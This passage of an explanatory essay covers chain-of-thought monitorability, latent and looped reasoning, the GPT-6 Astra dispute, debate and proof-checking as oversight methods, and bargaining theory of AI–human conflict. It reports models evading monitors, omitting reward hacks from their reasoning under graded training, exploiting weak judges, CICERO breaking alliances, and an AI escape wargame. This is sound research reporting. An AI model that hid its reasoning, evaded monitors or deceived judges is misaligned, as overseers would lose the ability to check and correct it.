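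In latent reasoning, a model uses its activations to carry out steps that it would otherwise have to write down. Developers can enable this in at least two ways.

One approach is to let a model reason without turning each intermediate result into a word. When a model chooses one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, it passes on at most about 18 bits of information. A list of 10,000 activations, stored with 16 bits each, could hold 160,000 bits. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, trained a small model to feed its final activations back in as the next input. On a test of logical planning, the model scored 97% and took about 14 steps on average. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5% and took about 49. On school mathematics problems, however, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored higher, 43% to 34%. A model that feeds back its activations could in principle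 reason for thousands of steps without producing any text.

The other way is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. An ordinary model sends its activations through each layer once and then produces a token. A looped model sends them through some of the layers, returns the result to an earlier layer and runs those layers again before it produces anything. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model with two opening layers, four layers that could repeat and two closing layers. If the middle four run 32 times, the activations pass through

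2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers

between one token and the next, although the model stores only eight.

Looping reduces the need for words because the model can complete more steps in each pass. The 1,000-step problem needs at least ten passes through 100 layers, and the model has to write something down between passes. If it runs all its layers twice in each pass, five passes may be enough, so it needs fewer notes. Understanding AI explains that looping is commercially appealing because a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 different layers, but takes up less memory and so costs less to run.

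Looping a fixed number of times doesn't remove the limit on a single pass. Even if a developer doubles the depth of each pass, the model must still write during long problems. A step that happens in the activations doesn't have to involve an alien concept, as the "spider" example showed, but it is harder to check than a written step, which anyone who reads English can at least begin to follow.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

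On 1 September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if the news was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He also observed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning.

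Pachocki replied the next day. He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth, but wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023 and couldn't do much in a single pass. Hashim takes Pachocki to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that other OpenAI researchers said the company had deliberately limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable.

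Many of the critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Kahn reports that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki's figure doesn't rule this out, since a company that has doubled the depth once can do so again. Four more doublings would make each pass 32 times as deep as GPT-4's.

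The figure also doesn't show how much a model can do with the depth it has. OpenAI's report on Astra found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra's reasoning texts were often shorter and more often left out evidence a monitor would need. An independent test cited by Understanding AI found that Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved half of such tasks, Astra would solve about 90%.

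According to The Stack, OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the decrease. OpenAI connected the decrease with Astra's greater ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. This explanation supports the decision to use looping but makes the outlook worse. OpenAI could remove looping if it were responsible, but if models need to write down less of their reasoning simply because they are more capable, every company that builds a better model will face the same problem.

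Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. In a joint letter, the three argued that leading companies should not do anything that makes monitoring harder while they still depend on it for safety.

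### What OpenAI's November study found

OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* on 10 November 2026, with Korbak still listed as an author. The study relies on two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems when it may not write any reasoning. The other, called controllability, is how well a model can change the form of its written reasoning when instructed to. A high score on either is a bad sign, because the first suggests that the model needs written reasoning less and the second that this reasoning may be a less natural record of how it reached its answer.

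Better pretraining raised the first measure. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, and developers measure success by log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −average of log P(next token | earlier tokens).

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI gives 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40% and 47%, respectively. Better prediction would plausibly reduce the need for notes. Human writers often state a result without the working, so a model that predicts the result well has probably learned to do some of that working in one pass.

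This could also explain why the problem became noticeable in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and rapid progress since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also writes about AI trends, suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it calculated the values from a small amount of text.

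Some architectural changes also improved the models' ability to work without notes. This doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about Astra in September, since a change can have an effect in general without being the main cause in one model. But OpenAI's own research does give some support to the critics' worry about further looping.

Reinforcement learning and data written by other models could increase models' control over their own reasoning. The finding about reinforcement learning is surprising because a March 2026 study from OpenAI and three universities found the opposite. Models in the study had to follow instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that reinforcement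 learning on problems with checkable answers reduced them more than tenfold. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, noted the mistake in its reasoning and then used the word four more times.

Both findings could be right. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, and training only on mathematics does not reward a model for following instructions about how to write its reasoning. A model trained on long tasks with many instructions about what to write might learn to follow such instructions in its reasoning as well. Training on model-written data could have a similar effect if the data contains reasoning that follows instructions closely.

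Recent scores are much higher. On reasoning texts of 750–1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rise across the industry may be less sudden than these figures suggest. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, which nobody knew because the test didn't exist when Google released the model.

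OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without notes may still write useful ones when it has the chance. A model that can change its reasoning on request may never do so otherwise, and could use the same ability to write more clearly when asked. Inc. Russia reports that in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. Because both proxies measure ability, researchers need other tests to find out how a model actually behaves.

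Even so, OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models can already sometimes evade monitoring, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to an OpenAI report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The conclusion is well supported for problems that models can now solve in a single pass, and the range of those problems is growing. It's weaker for very long problems, which no model with limited depth can solve without writing something down. But the decisions people most need to understand won't always be the ones that take the most steps. If a future system could judge in one pass whether a dam was safe, the engineers might have no reasoning to read, even if thousands of people lived below it.

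### Pachocki's position

Pachocki set out his view in the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He calls monitoring written reasoning OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. This approach depends on rewarding a model for its results without grading its reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad motive there. For the same reason, OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. If users could see embarrassing passages, the company would be under pressure to train the model not to write them, and the underlying motives might remain.

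Pachocki gives three reasons why the company can rely on this method less than before. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is hard to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without words.

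He thinks the method can still be saved. He hopes a better understanding of training will help, and that developers can combine written reasoning with monitors that read activations directly. But he expects that AI can safely advance only as fast as confidence in monitoring allows, and says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He has commercial reasons to defend Astra, so his admission that the method is weakening is more credible than his assurance that looping is under control.

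### What readable reasoning costs

Keeping AI reasoning easy to monitor can take more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) compared how well other AI systems could monitor models of different sizes. It found that a small model with a long chain of thought could often nearly match the performance of a larger model with a short one, and was much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. Every request would require it, and users might have to wait longer for answers. The size of the tax is uncertain because the comparison covered only mathematics, science and programming, and OpenAI trained each model only once. Using a smaller model may also become impossible for some tasks, however long it reasons.

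The same study found that developers could learn more by asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. The reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up was more informative than the answer. Developers need to ask only when something looks suspicious, so this uses less computation than requiring long reasoning every time.

Training a model to write readable reasoning has a different drawback. DeepSeek's reward for consistent language depends only on which language the text is in. If developers also grade the content, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Cheng cites a small experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which a model came under this kind of pressure. At first, the model's reasoning didn't mention 11.2% of its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a reward without properly doing the task. By the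 end of training, the share was 36.4%, so the reasoning would have looked more innocent even though the behaviour had got worse. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of reward hacks stayed roughly constant.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest a way to improve the text without grading it for good behaviour. They and their colleagues reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. If C is the reasoning and Y is the output, the quantity they want to increase is the mutual information

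I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the output before reading the reasoning, and the second is how uncertain the observer remains afterwards. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend closing a dam or keeping it open. Reasoning that always reveals which it will be carries one bit of information, and reasoning that fits both equally well carries none.

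Bakker, Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors after deliberate changes in training, and monitoring improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without those changes. This is the most encouraging recent result, because it suggests that developers can recover some of the lost ability to monitor reasoning. But the formula doesn't require the model to use English words in their ordinary sense. If "overshadow" always preceded one recommendation and "vantage" the other, the reasoning would carry the full bit of information without explaining the recommendation. The method probably depends on the habits that models acquire from human writing, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a model as capable as Astra.

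A company that limits looping, uses smaller models or accepts longer answers may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Pachocki has said he wants to prevent a "race into unmonitorability". In November he proposed that leading developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not train beyond them until they reach a milestone such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. OpenAI expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68–0.70, so an agreement would have to come soon to cover them.

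Perplexity would be an awkward basis for such an agreement. Mowshowitz notes that companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different collections, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also measures only pretraining. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models harder to read by adding loops. An agreement that protected readable reasoning would therefore also have to restrict depth between tokens, and outsiders would need a way to check compliance. They currently have little information. TNW reports that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice must give regulators samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but these may contain none of the reasoning in between.

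## Whether people can check work they cannot follow

People who can't read an AI system's reasoning may still be able to check its conclusion. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a much stronger party that might be lying. In some cases the checker doesn't need to understand the concept the claim is about.

### Checking by asking questions

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her a ball in each hand, hides them behind his back and decides at random whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she will be right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of surviving 20 rounds is

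(1/2)<sup>20</sup> = 1 in 1,048,576.

The man ends up with excellent evidence that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference. But he has learned only that his friend can tell them apart. She would do just as well if the balls were the same color and one had a small scratch, and she could be wrong about which ball is red.

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier tests it. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that two sets of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a verifier who has limited time and can toss coins. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The limits on time and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.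 For example, a computer could find out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board with a thousand rows, by trying every line of play, but as far as anyone knows, this could take far longer than the age of the universe. A powerful enough prover could still convince a verifier of the answer in a conversation of manageable length.

The proof builds on a way of checking an enormous sum. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial f with 100 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, adds up to K over all the combinations. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many for the verifier to add up. So the verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open. This is a short polynomial g(x), and the verifier confirms that

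g(0) + g(1) = K.

If K is wrong, g must be wrong too. The verifier now picks a random number r from a billion possibilities and asks the prover to show that g(r) is the correct sum over the other 99 variables. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than 10 values, so a wrong g will almost certainly give a wrong value at r. The prover then has to defend another false claim, with one variable fewer. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier can detect the false claim by calculating f for the chosen numbers. If each round's polynomial has degree at most 10, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most 100 × 10 in a billion, or one in a million. A verifier who accepts K can therefore be confident that it is right without learning anything about why.

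The theorem assumes that someone has stated the question exactly in mathematical terms, that the verifier makes no mistakes and that the prover can't predict the random numbers. The prover must also be able to calculate the honest answers, which may take more computing power than any real machine has. A superintelligence could therefore be right about something but unable to prove it to people this way.

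People also make mistakes when they check things. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the perfect verifier with a person. In its example, an organiser tests an AI-written conference schedule by choosing one of its requirements at random and comparing it with the records. If the schedule has J requirements and breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem. This protects little when J is large. If a schedule breaks one of its 1,000 requirements, 100 random checks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Checking the enormous sum works much better because one false total forces the prover into a claim that a check at almost any random number will expose.

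More checks protect better against false claims, but they give a tired person more chances to reject a true one. Someone who makes a mistake in 2% of checks has a two-thirds chance of completing 20 checks without a mistake. Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are more reliable than one large check that takes the same effort. They tried the approach only with a second AI model in the person's place, and the answers that passed were more accurate for some pairs of models but not others.

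### Debate

The verifier in an interactive proof has to know which questions will expose a lie. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving that job to a second AI system. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

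In the dam example, the system might have a four-million-step argument for closing the dam. Its opponent says it contains an error. The system states the result it reached halfway through, and the opponent says which half the error is in. They divide that half in the same way, and after 22 rounds only one step is left. The engineers can check that step themselves and ignore the rest. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

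This works only if the opponent can find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that an honest one knows it is wrong but can't say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Let N be the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into a million ranges, and claims of each range that no number in it divides N. Exactly one of these claims about the ranges is false, but the honest debater can only guess which and will almost always pick a true one. The judge then sees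 the debater fail to find a flaw and may conclude that there isn't one. Here the judge could run the quick test instead, but many disputes have no such shortcut.

Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side say that an argument is flawed without knowing where. One system, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimates turn out wrong in the direction she named.

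Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 90%, but insists that one of the ten must be false and that Alice's conclusion therefore fails. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 each time the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Over ten such debates, she can expect

(9 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.9) = 0.

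Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce suitable estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses, provided she makes only a few claims at a time. Each extra claim multiplies their upper limit on Bob's computation by about eight.

But Bob can now attack a sound argument by giving many of its claims slightly low probabilities. The method therefore only guarantees that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. But a proof may have 1,000 steps that must all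 be right. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the proof's chance of failing could be as high as 100%, so ρ is 1,000.

If Alice can't find a stable version of a true argument, she will probably lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think rejecting a true argument is the safer mistake, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements being exactly right. This caution is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but it could exclude long and delicate arguments that only a superintelligence could find. The paper also shows how easily experts can miss a flaw. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

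### Weaker judges and stronger systems

These theorems don't show how well real models debate or how well real judges follow the debates. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. It used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In the table, the strongest model is 400 points above the weakest overseer, so people would prefer its answers to the overseer's about ten times in eleven.

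| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which each model that passes inspection helps to oversee a stronger one. Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in the debates, and stronger debaters were not much better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues used simple games and instructed the models to deceive, so the percentages are poor predictions of how often oversight would fail in practice, though they do suggest that it could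 fail often.

In studies up to 2024, debate helped most when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. A judge who has all the information but can't work out the answer is closer to a person overseeing a superintelligence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this case with programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. On a score that gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, judges in three of five pairings did 7 to 16 points better than when the first model defended its own answer. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to summarise its comments without checking them. Further rounds of argument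 brought no measurable improvement in any pairing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific topics few of them would know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the basic experiment, each person read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one of which had to defend a false statement. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

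Debate improved people's accuracy, but not by much. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 people out of 92, and if all 92 had guessed, there would be about a one in eleven chance that at least 53 would be right. Accuracy reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

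A system may also learn to exploit its judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematical problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver worked alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic added, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing more, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which could also prevent it from explaining a complicated mistake.

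The best results came when a critic could identify a mistake and the judge would check it. None of these experiments involved a system better than every expert. The researchers also knew the right answers, and the debaters were opponents, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, people already rely on work that nobody could read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². They showed how to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. They reduced the roughly 10<sup>2355</sup> possible colourings to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two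 days. A separate program checked the result, but nobody has found a short explanation of why the limit is 7,825.

Proof checkers such as Lean can verify proofs that contain new ideas as well as long lists of cases. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the 722 papers it published in October 2026, and said that results without one could contain errors. If Lean accepts a proof and has no bugs, the statement follows from the axioms, whether or not the author was honest, understood the proof, or was human.

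Readers can therefore skip the proof, but someone still has to understand the statement it proves. For convenience, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose engineers define a dam as safe if the load on it divided by its strength is less than 1. Lean would then accept a proof that a dam with zero strength is safe, and every step of the proof would be correct.

*KI-Beweis* (2025) describes an AI system that proved an easier statement than the one people were interested in. The company Harmonic announced that its system had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which had been open for more than 30 years, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out that the problem had two versions and the system had solved the easier one. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out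 an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem. Without that condition, the answer followed from a known theorem, but experts had overlooked this for years.

With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians therefore had to check what Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved as well as whether the proof was valid. The statement is short. It says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2,

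where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained a version of this statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 files passed and that the main results used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption.

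Several other checkers also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checks used a copy that contained no running code, in case the original files held something malicious. People would need the same precaution with any proof from a machine they didn't trust.

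By early December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute still hadn't decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof. That includes Alpöge, who admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Others have started working out the ideas, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation.

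Checking the proof by computer was useful only because mathematicians already understood the statement. If a machine stated a theorem in its own alien concepts, Lean could confirm it, but people still wouldn't know what it meant.

### A limit on trusted systems

Instead of checking each answer, people might hope to build one system that they could trust completely. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit on this. Their theorem, from the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, is that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

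- It is accurate, which means that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust it, which means that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at a human level, which means that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

A simplified version of the proof uses a system A that checks whether computer programs eventually stop, and that always finishes. A programmer writes a program G that runs A to check whether G itself will stop. If A outputs "yes", G runs for ever, and otherwise G stops. A "yes" would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never outputs it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G stops, but A can't output that correct answer.

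The theorem has little effect on ordinary uses of AI. The programmer had to design G around A, and A could still outdo people on every other problem. The human proof also assumes that A is accurate and fails if it isn't. People can face the same kind of problem. Someone asked "Will you answer 'no'?" can't truthfully say "yes" or "no", although a bystander who sees them stay silent knows the answer.

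Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions could avoid the conflict, such as requiring a system to match people only on problems that don't refer to the system itself. People could also regard the system as very probably accurate, which would give them strong evidence that G stops but no proof. Letting the system give probabilities would not avoid the conflict. If its probabilities must always be within 25 percentage points of the truth, the system still has to decline to answer on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

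They extend the theorem from programs that stop to programs that never do anything harmful. A harmless, accurate and trusted safety checker could not certify some programs that people could prove harmless. People could check those programs themselves, which makes this limit less serious.

### Questions without a checker

Most decisions people would want a superintelligence to help with are not theorems. Suppose the system recommends removing the dam permanently and says this policy is "good for people". To check this with Lean, someone would have to define "good for people" exactly, perhaps as saving lives without lowering average income. Even if Lean confirmed that the policy met this definition, people could still object that it would destroy a village. They could add a condition about villages, but they couldn't list everything that matters to them in situations they had never imagined,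 any more than Conitzer's ants could.

Even with a perfect definition, mathematics alone can't establish how much rain will fall or whether the villagers will find new work, so a proof would have to assume answers. Lean can't check whether those assumptions are true. The system would probably know more about the river than anyone else, so people might have to rely on it for the assumptions as well as the proof.

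The other methods have similar limits. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements with no definite truth value, and note that formal analyses of debate treat the final human judgements as defining what is correct. This is sensible if the last question is what a gauge reads, but much less so if it is whether a family that has to move loses more than a town gains in safety. People disagree about such questions, and a skilled debater could lead them through a series of small, reasonable-seeming judgements to a policy that most of them would reject.

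It would also be hard to notice if a system had learned to exploit its judges. Kenton and colleagues could see their solver's accuracy fall because they had the answers to the mathematical problems. A developer who trained a system to give policy advice would see only that the judges liked the advice more and more, which could mean that the advice had improved or that the system had become more persuasive.

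People can still check parts of such a recommendation. They can recalculate the water levels, test the system's forecasts against past floods and ask the villagers what they would lose. A second AI system might point out which assumption mattered most. The engineers could also lower the reservoir for one season and see what happened before removing the dam. Such trials work best for policies that people can reverse and whose effects appear quickly. If the main benefit would come in fifty years, or if nobody could rebuild the dam, people would have to decide while still trusting the system for much of the case for the policy.

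## Whether failed understanding leads to conflict

If the engineers refuse to remove a dam because they can't check the case for removing it, they and the system have a dispute. Most disputes never turn violent, because both sides lose something by fighting. Political scientists have studied why some do, and a failure to understand each other is only part of the explanation.

### Why two sides would ever fight

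Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states go to war when both would be better off reaching the same outcome without paying for the fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole prize, and fighting would cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. On average, war is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share, x, satisfies

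p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

If A would win a war with probability 0.8 and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize is better for both than war. Such a range exists as long as both sides lose something by fighting, neither likes gambling and they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks even prizes that seem hard to divide can usually be divided in some way. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

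Now suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.95, while B puts A's chance at 0.6. A won't accept less than 0.85 and B won't offer more than 0.7, so they can't agree. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates differ by more than the combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.35 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side's loss from fighting were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would accept as little as 0.75 and B would offer up to 0.8, so they could reach a deal despite the same disagreement.

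Fearon doesn't think this fully explains war, because rational opponents would realise that the other side might know something they didn't and have reason to share information. But each can also gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans, which stops them from sharing information honestly. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders understood the warning but expected Russia to bluster, so it had little effect.

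Secrets can be just as hard to share. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, but revealing the plan would have weakened it. An AI system that had found a gap in people's defences would have the same problem, as would people with a secret way to shut the system down.

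### What talk can convey when aims differ

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that differing aims limit communication even when both sides understand every word the same way. Suppose the system knows what share of the reservoir the engineers would drain if they had all its information, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The system always wants to drain slightly more than that, by an amount b. If the engineers believed its exact figures, it would add b to each one. They would expect this and subtract b, so it would add more, and no exact figure would be believable.

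Vaguer statements can still be honest, because the system would often have to exaggerate by more than it wants in order to reach the next category. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the number of messages that can carry information is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b is 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the system can use only three.

| Share the engineers would want to drain | What the system tells them | What they drain |
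|---|---|---|
| 0–13% | "A little" | 7% |
| 13–47% | "Some" | 30% |
| 47–100% | "A lot" | 73% |

When the right share is on the border between "a little" and "some", at just over 13%, the system would like to drain just over 18%. That is halfway between 7% and 30%, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. If b fell to 1/100, the system could use seven messages. If b were 1/4 or more, the engineers could learn nothing from its messages.

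This result assumes that the system gives up nothing by sending a message and that the engineers can't check what it says. They would learn more if they could check even part of the system's case. In Fearon's own model, though, talk achieves even less. Whether or not a state is willing to fight, it wants its rival to demand as little as possible, so the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears. A state can make itself more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but this can also make war more likely.

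A fluent AI can exploit the same weakness. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites Meta's program CICERO, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later breaks. The players could understand its messages but not rely on them. Since Diplomacy often rewards betrayal, the example shows that AI systems can break agreements but is little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

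### Promises that neither side can enforce

Two sides can also fight when they agree on all the facts. Suppose people and an AI system have to divide a resource worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight now, people have a 70% chance of winning, and the winner takes both resources. By next year the system will have improved, and people's chance will be 20%. Fighting leaves each side 0.1 worse off.

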